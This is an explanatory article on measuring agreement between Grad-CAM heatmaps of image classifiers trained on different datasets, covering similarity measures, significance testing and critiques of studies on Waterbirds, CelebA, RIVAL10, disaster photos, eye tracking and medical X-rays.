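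The share of the heatmap inside the object mask uses all the values. With $m_i = 1$ on the object and 0 elsewhere, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Faint background can lower this share considerably. If an object's four cells each have a value of 1 and the other 45 cells of a 7 × 7 grid have 0.1, the share is only 0.47. By contrast, a heatmap whose only nonzero cell is on a car's wing mirror has a share of 1.

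Moayeri and colleagues also measure how much of the object is highlighted. They take the brightest pixels that together hold 75% of the heatmap's total, then compute the fraction of the object that these pixels cover. Birds and ships did better on this measure than on several others, probably because their masks were smaller and so easier to cover.

### Correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation compares how two heatmaps vary around their averages, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Cosine similarity has the same form without subtracting the averages:

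$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}, \qquad \cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Multiplying a heatmap by a positive constant changes neither cosine similarity nor Pearson correlation. Adding a constant changes only cosine similarity, which makes it misleading for heatmaps with a raised background. Take two 7 × 7 heatmaps that are 0.5 everywhere except for a single peak of 1, in a different cell of each. Their cosine similarity is 0.98 and their Pearson correlation is −0.02. Grad-CAM values are never negative, so cosine similarity can't fall below 0, and unrelated heatmaps usually score well above it. For the mismatched X-ray models of Halimi Milani and colleagues, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 and the average Pearson correlation was −0.02.

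Pearson correlation can be misleadingly high when both heatmaps are dark at the edges. Suppose two models each highlight 12 of the central 25 cells in a 7 × 7 grid, with six cells in common, about the number expected by chance. The correlation is 0.04 within the central area but 0.34 over the whole grid, because the 24 dark edge cells count as agreement.

Spearman's rank correlation ranks each heatmap's cells from faintest to brightest, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It depends on the order of the cells, not on how sharply the heatmap peaks. The two ten-cell heatmaps used earlier to compare thresholds have a rank correlation of 1, a Pearson correlation of 0.93, and an IoU of 0.33 when thresholded at half the maximum.

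Rank correlation gives the order of nearly dark cells as much weight as the order of bright ones. If two heatmaps have the same two bright cells in the same order, but their other 47 cells are almost zero and in opposite orders, the rank correlation is −0.76, while the Pearson correlation is close to 1. Rank correlation is a poor choice when much of the heatmap is numerical noise.

### SSIM

SSIM compares the averages ($\mu$), variances ($\sigma^2$) and covariance ($\sigma_{ab}$) of two images:

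$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}.$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows across the image and average the results.

The constants also make SSIM equal to 1 in any window where both heatmaps are zero. If 60% of the windows are blank in both heatmaps and the rest have an SSIM of 0, the average is 0.6. Two models can therefore look fairly similar just because both heatmaps are mostly blank. SSIM also depends on the window size and the method used to enlarge the heatmaps, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

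### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and Wasserstein distance measure how much two heatmaps differ, so identical heatmaps score 0. Both treat each heatmap as a probability distribution. Dividing each heatmap's values by their total gives $\hat a_i$ and $\hat b_i$, and each set adds up to 1.

KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(\hat a \,\|\, \hat b) = \sum_i \hat a_i \ln \frac{\hat a_i}{\hat b_i}.$$

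KL divergence depends on which heatmap comes first. It has no upper limit, as *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) notes. A single cell where $\hat b_i$ is zero and $\hat a_i$ is not makes it infinite. The ReLU in Grad-CAM produces many zeros, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator, and this constant can determine the result. For two single-cell peaks in different places, KL is about 14 with a constant of $10^{-6}$ and about 36 with $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) also warns that very sparse maps score badly on KL.

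Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other:

$$W = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from cell $i$ to cell $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The amounts leaving each cell must add up to $\hat a_i$, and those arriving must add up to $\hat b_j$. It is the only measure here that depends on how far apart two separate highlights are.

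Earth mover's distance can mislead when the evidence is in several places. Suppose a heatmap has half its total on each of two wheels that are six cells apart. A second heatmap with a single peak on one wheel is at a distance of 3, because half the total has to move six cells. A heatmap with a single peak on the empty road midway between the wheels is also at a distance of 3, because the whole total has to move three cells. With three or more scattered highlights, a peak in the empty space between them can have a smaller distance than a peak on any one of them.

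Programs sometimes use the name for a different measure. Halimi Milani and colleagues' formula sums the weighted differences between matching cells. It doesn't move anything between cells, so the result may not change with the distance between two peaks.

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) tested several of these measures by scoring four simple predictions of fixation maps, which showed where 39 people had looked in 300 photographs. One of the measures was histogram overlap, which adds up the smaller of $\hat a_i$ and $\hat b_i$ over all cells.

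| Prediction | Pearson (higher is better) | Histogram overlap (higher is better) | KL (lower is better) | Wasserstein (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's fixations, compared with everyone else's | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| A centred blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Fixations from a different photograph | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

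Pearson correlation and Wasserstein distance both ranked the real person's fixation map first. KL divergence ranked it last, below a map with no information, because one person's fixations leave many cells at zero. Sparse Grad-CAM heatmaps have the same problem with zeros.

### Attention-IoU

Serianni and colleagues wanted a measure that resembles IoU but needs no threshold. Their Attention-IoU is

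$$\frac{\sum_i \hat a_i \hat b_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{\hat a_i + \hat b_i}{2}\right)^2}.$$

This measure can compare two heatmaps, or a heatmap and an object mask. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Multiplying either map by a constant doesn't change the score, and neither does enlarging both maps by the same factor.

For the maps [1, 0] and [0.5, 0.5], the numerator of Attention-IoU is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average of the two maps is [0.75, 0.25], and its squared values add up to the denominator, 0.625, so Attention-IoU is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Keeping every cell above zero gives masks of one and two cells that share one cell, so their ordinary IoU is 1/2 = 0.5.

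The higher number doesn't mean that Attention-IoU has found more agreement. When both maps are masks, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{4J}{1 + 3J},$$

which turns 0.5 into 0.8. Chance levels rise in the same way. Two unrelated half-image masks have an expected Attention-IoU of about 0.67, and two unrelated 20% masks about 0.33. A score of 0.67 may therefore mean no agreement at all, and readers shouldn't judge it by the standards they use for IoU.

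Avoiding a threshold is still an advantage. The IoU of the two ten-cell heatmaps ranged from 0.33 to 1 depending on the threshold, while their Attention-IoU is 0.97. But that value barely reflects how much more concentrated one heatmap is than the other, so a measure of spread is also useful.

Serianni and colleagues point out another limitation of every measure of location. Two classifiers can use different features in the same place, such as the colour of a car door and its shape, and their heatmaps will still match.

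### Two peaks one cell apart

The following table compares three pairs of 7 × 7 heatmaps. In the first pair, each heatmap has a single bright cell, and the two cells are neighbours. In the second, the bright cells are four cells apart. In the third, one heatmap has a single bright cell and the other has a uniform 3 × 3 block centred on it. All other cells are zero.

| Measure | Peaks one cell apart | Peaks four cells apart | Peak and surrounding block |
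|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Dice | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attention-IoU | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pearson and rank correlation | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| SSIM, with the whole grid as one window | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | Infinite | Infinite | 2.2, or infinite in the other direction |
| Wasserstein distance, in cells | 1 | 4 | 1.07 |

Only Wasserstein distance differs between the first two pairs. It is also about the same for the neighbouring peaks as for the peak and the block, while every other measure shows no agreement between the neighbouring peaks.

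When two models' heatmaps highlight neighbouring cells, whether the difference matters depends on the research question. If the cells are two parts of a car's bonnet, the models probably agree for practical purposes. If one cell is the edge of the car and the other is the road, a small Wasserstein distance hides the difference the researcher is looking for. A reasonable default for two heatmaps on the same grid is Pearson correlation, which is symmetric and needs no threshold, with Wasserstein distance as a check for small shifts. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018), a review of models that predict where people look, treats such measures as complementary.

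### Averaging over images

To compare two models over many images, a researcher can compute the similarity of their heatmaps for each image and average the similarities, or average each model's heatmaps and compare the two averages. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose model A highlights the left half of one photograph and the right half of another, while model B does the reverse. Their heatmaps do not overlap on either photograph, so the average similarity is 0. But each model's average heatmap is uniform, so the two averages are identical.

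Real photographs have a similar problem. Bylinskii and colleagues note that averaging fixations over many images produces a central blob, and averaging heatmaps of centred objects should do much the same. Average heatmaps are more informative when a given cell covers the same part of the subject in every image, as in aligned faces or X-rays. Halimi Milani and colleagues rely on this alignment when they compare each heatmap with the reference model's average. For ordinary photographs, it is better to compute similarities between individual heatmaps and then average those similarities.

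Averaging heatmaps over *models* from five training runs gives a smoother map than any single model's, so two such averages usually agree better than two single-model heatmaps do. Comparing their agreement with a seed baseline from single models would make the datasets look more alike than they are.

IoU can be combined across images by averaging the individual scores or by pooling, which divides the sum of all the intersections by the sum of all the unions. *Echofilter* (2022), a study of underwater sonar recordings, averages the IoUs of separate recordings for one dataset and pools them for two others. Suppose one image has a shared area of 18 cells and a combined area of 20, and another has 0 and 2. The average IoU is 0.45, and the pooled IoU is 18/22, or 0.82. Averaging gives every image the same weight, while pooling gives more weight to images with large masks, so a model's larger highlights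 can dominate the result.

The spread of the correlations matters as well as their average. For the matched X-ray models, Pearson correlations averaged 0.40 but ranged from −0.77 to 0.94. Models that agreed moderately on every image could have the same average.

### Testing for an effect of the dataset

The permutation test described earlier checks whether heatmaps are more similar within datasets than between them. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between models $j$ and $k$, averaged over the test images. The test statistic is

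$$T = \text{mean of } s_{jk} \text{ within datasets} - \text{mean of } s_{jk} \text{ between datasets}.$$

If the dataset made no difference, the labels "trained on A" and "trained on B" would be interchangeable. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible label assignments that give a $T$ at least as large as the actual assignment does.

With four models per dataset, there are 12 pairs within datasets and 16 between them. Suppose every pair within a dataset has a similarity of 0.80 and every pair between datasets has 0.60, so $T$ is 0.20. The 35 possible groupings give three values of $T$:

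- In the real grouping, $T$ is 0.20.
- In 16 groupings, each group has one model from the wrong dataset, and $T$ is 0.025.
- In 18 groupings, each group has two models from each dataset, and $T$ is −0.033.

Only the real grouping reaches 0.20, so the p-value is 1/35, the lowest possible with four models per dataset.

The dataset labels must be shuffled between whole models. Each model appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary t-test on them would overstate the evidence. Shuffling images would be worse, since the trained model is the unit of replication. Each model should also have its own random seed. If a model trained on A and a model trained on B share their starting weights, that may make their maps more similar, and the labels are no longer interchangeable.

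A result can be significant because one group is less consistent than the other, even if the two groups don't highlight different places. Suppose models trained on A have an average similarity of 0.95 with each other, models trained on B have 0.55, and the average between the groups is 0.65. $T$ is positive, at 0.10, but the B models resemble the A models more than they resemble each other. Dataset B may mainly make training less consistent. Reporting the two within-dataset averages separately shows this difference in consistency.

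The researcher also has to choose the similarity measure before looking at the results. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. Similarity measures are correlated, so the chance is lower in practice, but picking the measure with the smallest p-value still makes a false finding more likely.

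## Measuring how much of the map falls on the object

With an annotated object mask, a researcher can score each model's heatmaps by how much of them falls on the object, then compare the scores instead of the heatmaps. The scores indicate which model attends more to the background, but two models can have the same score even if their heatmaps highlight opposite ends of the object.

### Waterbirds

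Serianni and colleagues tested their Attention-IoU measure on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset made by pasting cut-out birds from CUB onto photographs of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Researchers can choose the training set's bias, which is the percentage of birds on a matching background. At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird, while at 100% every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

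For each level of bias, 20 ResNet-18 networks were trained, starting from ImageNet weights. Half of the birds in the test images had a mismatched background. The mask score is the average Attention-IoU between the heatmap and the bird's mask. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

| Bias of the training set | Bird-mask score | Worst-group accuracy |
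|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| Relative fall | 42% | 74% |

This is strong evidence that the training data changed the heatmaps. The experiment varied only the pairing of birds and backgrounds, and the mask score fell by ten times the larger of the two standard deviations between training runs. A different architecture, EfficientNetV2-S, showed a very similar pattern. The accuracies also show, without any heatmap, that the models relied on the background. Guessing between two classes would give 0.50, so an accuracy of 0.21 means the models usually followed the background when it contradicted the bird.

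Serianni and colleagues write that the fall in the mask score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy. The two do fall together, but not in proportion, as the last row of the table shows. Proportions mean little here anyway, because a heatmap with no preference for the bird does not score zero. If the bird fills a share $p$ of the picture, a completely uniform heatmap has an Attention-IoU of

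$$\frac{4}{3 + 1/p},$$

which is 0.41 for a bird that fills 15% of the picture. A score of 0.42 could therefore mean that the heatmaps hardly favoured the bird at all.

Waterbirds is an easy case for a mask score because its built-in shortcut lies entirely outside the bird. Serianni and colleagues describe other ways for a classifier to fail on landbirds over water. It might rely on a single background object, such as a boat, or it might attend to the bird but have learned cues that don't carry over, for instance because the landbirds over water are in flight. In the second case, accuracy would fall while the mask score stayed high.

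### Blond and wavy hair in CelebA

On real photographs, mask score was no longer strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy. Serianni and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise the 40 attributes in CelebA, using a subset of 30,000 faces that has masks for features such as hair and nose. They compared mask score with worst-group accuracy for the 17 attributes that had a matching mask. The groups were combinations of the attribute and the dataset's binary label Male.

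Lipstick, for example, had a moderately high worst-group accuracy but a fairly low mask score, because the heatmaps also highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair. Serianni and colleagues suspect that the models were using signs of gender, since the correlation between predictions for lipstick and for Male had an absolute value of 0.88.

To look for such effects, they also computed a heatmap score, the average Attention-IoU between an attribute's heatmap and the heatmap for Male on the same image. Scores ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick and tended to be higher for attributes whose predictions correlated more strongly with Male. The lowest score is not clearly a sign of gender bias, since it is below the chance level of about 0.67 for half-image masks.

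Blond hair and wavy hair had similar correlations with Male but different heatmap scores. To test whether the training labels caused this difference, Serianni and colleagues changed the proportions of the four groups in the training set while keeping its size constant. This varied the correlation between each hair attribute and Male from −0.5 to −0.1. They calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the strength of that correlation and the heatmap score.

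| | Blond hair | Wavy hair |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with Male, ignoring the sign | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Heatmap score with Male | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Kendall's τ in the subsampling experiment | 0.007 | 0.785 |

Weakening the correlation in the training set lowered the heatmap score for wavy hair but made no significant difference for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues conclude that blond hair may have a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature related to both blond hair and Male. If so, rebalancing the labels may do little to remove the bias. This matters because many papers on reducing bias test their methods on blond hair in CelebA.

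The experiment is a good way to separate the effect of the labels from other causes, but a hidden confounder is only one explanation for the result. The heatmaps for blond and wavy hair differed mainly around the eyes and nose. Eyebrow colour is a legitimate clue to hair colour, and the heatmaps for Male also highlight the eyebrow region. A classifier that used eyebrow colour but not gender would therefore have a high heatmap score with Male, whatever the balance of the training set.

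Serianni and colleagues acknowledge this type of problem, which arises because heatmaps carry no information about colour, shape or texture. They found a clear case in eyeglasses, which had a heatmap score of 0.86 but a correlation of only 0.26 with Male. They trained new classifiers for Male, some only on faces with glasses and others only on faces without. On faces with glasses, the heatmaps for Male moved from the eyes to the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid useful features around the eyes. This suggests that the original models used different features for the two attributes. The researchers did not report a similar test for blond hair.

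An average score can also hide differences between groups of images. For moustaches, the heatmap score was 0.94 on faces not labelled Male. On faces labelled Male, it was 0.84 with a moustache and 0.82 without. The models seem to have relied on gender mostly to rule moustaches out.

### RIVAL10

An earlier study compared mask overlap with the effect of damaging the object or the background. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues released RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and trucks, with a mask for every object. They used it to test ResNets and vision transformers with various kinds of pretraining. They trained only a new final layer for each network, and every model was more than 90% accurate on the test images.

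In their noise tests, they added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, with ten repetitions for each of roughly 5,000 test images. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\; 1 - \bar a)}.$$

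The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so models that tolerate noise well can be compared with models that don't. Accuracies of 0.6 with a noisy object and 0.8 with a noisy background average 0.7, for which the largest possible gap is 0.6, so the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative score means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

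Models differed considerably on this measure. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a network more robust, were the least sensitive to the object relative to the background. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with less robustness to such perturbations.

The heatmaps did not show these differences. With heatmaps thresholded at half their maximum, the average IoU with the object masks was similar across models but varied much more between classes. The noise tests also showed large differences between classes, and predictions for ships and birds were often more sensitive to noise in the background than on the object. When the heatmap missed the object, it often highlighted water in ship images, and branches or bird feeders in bird images.

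Moayeri and colleagues conclude that heatmaps may not fully show what a model is sensitive to. The noise tests are also imperfect, because the noise is unlike most natural changes to a photograph and a network may react to the noise itself. The models also had different architectures, which makes their heatmaps harder to compare. Even so, measuring only the overlap would not have revealed a large difference between the models.

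Because overlap differs between classes, a test set with more ships than another can have a lower average overlap for the same model. Reporting the overlap for each class separately avoids this, although differences in object size within a class can still affect the overlap.

### Disaster photographs

*A Novel Disaster Image Dataset and Characteristics Analysis using Attention Model* (Niloy, Arif and colleagues, 2021) used overlap with human annotations to argue that one training set was better than another. The team collected 13,720 images of fires, floods, damaged buildings and similar scenes, along with undamaged ones. They trained one VGG-16, modified for CAM, on these images and another on an existing collection, which they call the UCI dataset. Six people drew boxes around the parts of 200 test images that led them to recognise the disaster. With CAM heatmaps binarised at 15% of the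 maximum, the average IoU with the boxes was 0.53 for the classifier trained on the new dataset and 0.45 for the one trained on UCI. A comparison using Grad-CAM++ and a ResNet-101 gave 0.56 and 0.49.

The design favours the new dataset because the test images were hand-picked from it. When Niloy and colleagues left wildfires out of the training set, the overlap fell from 0.53 to 0.50, and when they also left out droughts, it fell to 0.49. Both kinds of image appear in the test set, and leaving them out of training lowered the overlap by half as much as the difference between the datasets. Niloy and colleagues also tested both classifiers on UCI images, where average accuracy was 71.25% for the classifier trained on the new dataset and 68.62% for the other, but they report no overlap for those images.

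The two classifiers also had very different average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, scoring 0.96 and 0.42 on the 200 test images. Because Niloy and colleagues drew each heatmap for the predicted class, many of the UCI classifier's heatmaps probably show evidence for a wrong label. Its F1 score for fire was 0.03, far below what random guessing among six classes would give, so the class labels of the two datasets may not have matched. Niloy and colleagues also report no repeated training runs for the overlap, so the difference of 0.08 cannot be compared with the variation between random seeds.

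Their more convincing observation is that classifiers trained on UCI often highlighted fire engines in pictures of fires. Many of the fire images in UCI contain a fire engine, so the classifiers may be using it as a shortcut. One could test this by checking whether they also predict a fire for images of parked fire engines.

### Human attention as a reference

Annotator-drawn boxes and eye tracking are two ways to record what people consider relevant, and they can give quite different references. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, asked 25 people to sort 60 photographs into six categories while a camera tracked their eyes. The participants then repeated the task while deliberately looking at the most relevant areas. In a third round, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse.

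Müller and colleagues compared the human maps with Grad-CAM heatmaps from a ResNet-152 trained on scene photographs. A third of the photographs used in the comparison showed a lighthouse or a windmill, a third an office or a dining room, and a third a desert or a wheat field. They reduced every map to its top 5% of pixels, so the Dice score expected by chance is 0.05.

| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
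|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM and drawn outlines | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Spontaneous and deliberate gaze | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawn outlines | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

For lighthouses and windmills, the human maps agree fairly well with each other, so they provide a reasonably stable reference. For landscapes, the same people's gaze and drawings overlap by only 0.17, hardly more than gaze and Grad-CAM do. Some participants outlined nearly all the sand in a desert, while others picked a small patch. A low score against either kind of map is therefore weak evidence, for landscapes, that the network attends to the wrong thing.

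Eye movements also include looks that have little to do with the category, as people tended to look at the centre of the picture, at faces and at boats near a lighthouse. These habits don't affect the drawings, but people may not know which parts of a picture they needed. The drawings also come from people who already knew the pictures well, because everyone saw the same 60 pictures three times, always with the drawing round last.

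The effect of image type depended on the measure. When Müller and colleagues replaced the Dice score with Pearson correlations between the full maps, agreement with Grad-CAM was about the same for objects, indoor scenes and landscapes. Drawings correlated with the heatmaps at 0.54, and the two kinds of gaze at 0.28 and 0.29. A study that compares two models with human attention should therefore use the same images, method of recording attention and measure for both. It should also not treat the human map as the correct answer.

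### Training a classifier to attend to the object

If attention to the background causes failures on new images, then training a model to attend to the object should help it generalise. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained networks in this way. For each training image, their method computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the true class. Let $\alpha$ be the heatmap's average value inside the object mask and $\beta$ its average outside. The method then minimises

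$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha),$$

averaged over the images in a batch, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The term is lowest when the heatmap is 1 everywhere on the object and 0 everywhere else, so it rewards covering the whole object as well as avoiding the background.

Hundal and colleagues trained six architectures on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, using ten training and test splits of each dataset. The average IoU between heatmaps and object masks ranged from 34% to 81% with CAMAL and from 2% to 14% with ordinary training. A small highlight entirely on a large pet also has a low IoU, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the ordinarily trained models didn't use the object.

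Average accuracy was higher with CAMAL in 16 of the 18 combinations of architecture and dataset. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 12 percentage points, and not all of them were statistically significant. Another comparison in the paper weakens the case that these gains came from attending to the object. Hundal and colleagues also trained models using rough target regions from CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions. Those models had an IoU of only 2% to 13%, yet CAMAL was more accurate than they were in just half of the combinations. Better overlap with the object therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. The extra term may help in a more general way, such as by making the network less likely to overfit. Hundal and colleagues say that the main benefit may be in the heatmaps, with smaller gains in performance.

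The method trains for high IoU, so a high score isn't independent evidence that the network uses the object. A network might learn to produce a well-placed heatmap without changing much of what it relies on. Hundal and colleagues checked this by removing pixels in order of their heatmap value and recording the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower with CAMAL than with ordinary training. This suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered more, though the change is far smaller than the change in IoU.

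These experiments also don't show whether CAMAL helps on other datasets, because they measure accuracy on held-out images from the same collection. If a breed tends to appear against the same background in both the training and test images, a classifier can use that background without losing accuracy. A stronger test would train on one collection of pet images, with and without the extra term, and measure accuracy on another.

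### Is attention off the object an error?

A higher mask score is often taken to mean a better classifier. This assumes that the evidence for a class should come from the object.

On Waterbirds, the models that attended least to the bird also failed most often when the background changed. Müller and colleagues cite similar failures on natural photographs, where networks missed cows on a beach or detected sheep on empty green hills. A class label is usually meant to describe the object, and a classifier that relies on the surroundings is right only while they stay typical.

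However, context is often real evidence. Knowing the type of scene helps people find and recognise objects in it. Some categories, such as deserts, have no object separate from the background. Moayeri and colleagues cite a finding that removing spurious features from a model can lower its accuracy and affect some groups more than others. When an object is small, blurred or partly hidden, a classifier that ignored the background would discard information that a sensible person would use.

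Much of the disagreement is about whether a classifier uses context in addition to the object or instead of it. People recognise objects better in typical surroundings, but they can still recognise a cow on a beach. Some networks may be similar. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and retrained only the final layer, transformers kept their high accuracy, even though noise tests had shown that they use backgrounds. The ResNets did not recover in the same way. A heatmap of an unaltered photograph can't separate these cases, because it may highlight the water around a ship whether or not the network could recognise the ship without it. To tell them apart, it is necessary to change the background and check the prediction.

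Where the classifier will be used also matters. For sorting a newspaper's archive, fire engines are a reasonable sign of a fire, and an occasional mistake does little harm. Niloy and colleagues, however, have in mind a system that spots disasters in social media posts and alerts the authorities. The same cue is nearly useless for that purpose, because fire engines usually arrive only after someone has called the fire brigade.

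## Comparing models trained on different data without object masks

Most image collections have no object masks, so researchers often compare one model's heatmaps directly with another's. This can show that a change in the training data changed the heatmaps, but not which model attends to the right thing, because neither heatmap is known to be correct.

### Catching a model trained on the wrong X-rays

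An orthodontic image classifier will return an answer even for a kind of X-ray it was not trained on. Halimi Milani and colleagues tried to detect such cases from the heatmaps. They used two datasets. One has scans of the spheno-occipital synchondrosis (SOS), a growth joint at the base of the skull, sorted into five stages of closure. The other has side-view X-rays of patients whose lower jaw sits too far forward, sorted by whether they were treated with or without surgery. They trained ResNets and a ConvNeXt on each dataset. The reference model was a ConvNeXt with an added attention module, trained only on SOS images.

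For each test case, they compared one heatmap of an SOS image with the reference model's average heatmap, using seven measures. The heatmap came from a model trained on similar data in 274 cases (matched) and from a model trained on other data in 312 (mismatched). They gave the seven values to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it by five-fold cross-validation. The forest was right in 87.5% of cases, compared with 53% for always answering "mismatched".

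The last column of the table divides the difference between the two averages by the typical standard deviation within a group.

| Measure | Mismatched models | Matched models | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.39 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| SSIM | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| "Wasserstein distance" (a weighted difference between matching cells) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.02 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
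| KL divergence | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Dice | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.8 |

IoU and Dice, which compare masks, separate the groups least. If the values were normally distributed, the best cut-off on IoU alone would classify about 66% of cases correctly, compared with about 78% for cosine similarity. Cosine similarity and SSIM also depend on how spread out a heatmap is, so part of the separation may come from differences in spread rather than location.

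The mismatched models' IoU of 0.32 matches chance only if each mask covers half the image. Some masks were probably smaller, because the lowest IoU in this group was 0, and two half-image masks have an IoU of 0 only if one covers exactly the half that the other leaves out. If the reference mask covers half the image and the other covers 30%, the IoU expected by chance is 0.23. The mismatched models may therefore have agreed with the reference slightly more than chance, or no more than chance.

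In a second experiment, Halimi Milani and colleagues replaced each heatmap with the summed activations of the network's first convolutional layer, $\sum_k |f_k(p)|$, and used the same seven measures. Accuracy rose to 99.4%, which makes the heatmaps look unnecessary. These maps don't depend on a gradient or a class, and the first layer responds only to simple local patterns such as edges. A random forest can therefore tell the two groups of models apart without any information about what supports their predictions. First-layer maps did less well at detecting rotated SOS images, with 80% accuracy.

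The random forest could have achieved its near-perfect score by recognising individual networks from its training data instead of learning what distinguishes the datasets. The cases come from only a few networks, and Halimi Milani and colleagues do not describe keeping all the cases from one network in the same fold. Each network passes every image through the same first-layer filters, which may leave a pattern that identifies the network. Leaving out all the cases from one network at a time would test this.

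The labels also limit the conclusion, because a case counted as acceptable if the model had trained on similar data, whatever its heatmap highlighted. Halimi Milani and colleagues write that their method keeps models that attend to clinically meaningful anatomy and that it excluded some SOS models with inconsistent heatmaps. But under their labels, each of those exclusions is an error. The mismatched models had also learned a different task with different classes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task.

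A simpler solution to the practical problem worked better. Halimi Milani and colleagues added a sixth class to the SOS classifier for irrelevant X-rays and trained it with examples of them. It recognised the 176 jaw X-rays in the test set with a precision and recall of 1.00, and did equally well in a separate test with 181 X-rays of another kind. Based on the published recall figures, accuracy on the five SOS stages was about 82% in the first test and 80% in the second, compared with 80% for the reference model. However, the classifier had trained on the same kinds of irrelevant X-ray, so these results don't show that it would reject an unfamiliar kind.

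### Data augmentation on CIFAR-10

Varying one property of the training data while keeping the task fixed gives a cleaner comparison. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, did this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. They tested seven augmentations:

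- affine transformation, which rotates, shifts, scales or shears the image
- CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another image
- colour jitter
- elastic distortion
- histogram equalisation
- random cropping
- Gaussian blur

Dorneles and colleagues trained one baseline model without augmentation and three models per augmentation, each with a different random seed. All 22 models had the same starting weights. They also kept the source images in the same order across the augmented datasets. For each of the 10,000 test images, they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each model's predicted class. They then compared each augmented model's heatmap with the baseline's and averaged the results over the three seeds.

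Dorneles and colleagues' main measure, the overlap rate, is the IoU of the brightest 20%, 10% or 5% of pixels. For every augmentation, the overlap rate was lower for the top 10% than for the top 20%, and lowest for the top 5%. They conclude that broadly similar regions are important to the augmented models and the baseline, but that the most important details differ.

The overlap between unrelated masks also falls as the masks shrink. The table below gives the expected IoU for unrelated heatmaps and for heatmaps whose values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Real heatmaps aren't normally distributed, so the last column only illustrates the effect.

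| Pixels kept | Unrelated heatmaps | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Top 10% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Top 5% | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The IoU in the last column halves between the top 20% and the top 5%, although the relationship between the heatmaps stays the same. Relative to chance, the overlap rises from 2.5 times to 5.4 times. The correction for chance described earlier doesn't fully remove the fall, as the corrected values are 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12. We should therefore expect the overlap rate to fall for any two heatmaps that agree moderately. A fall supports the conclusion only if it is steeper than this, but Dorneles and colleagues show their overlap rates as box plots without comparing them with a chance level.

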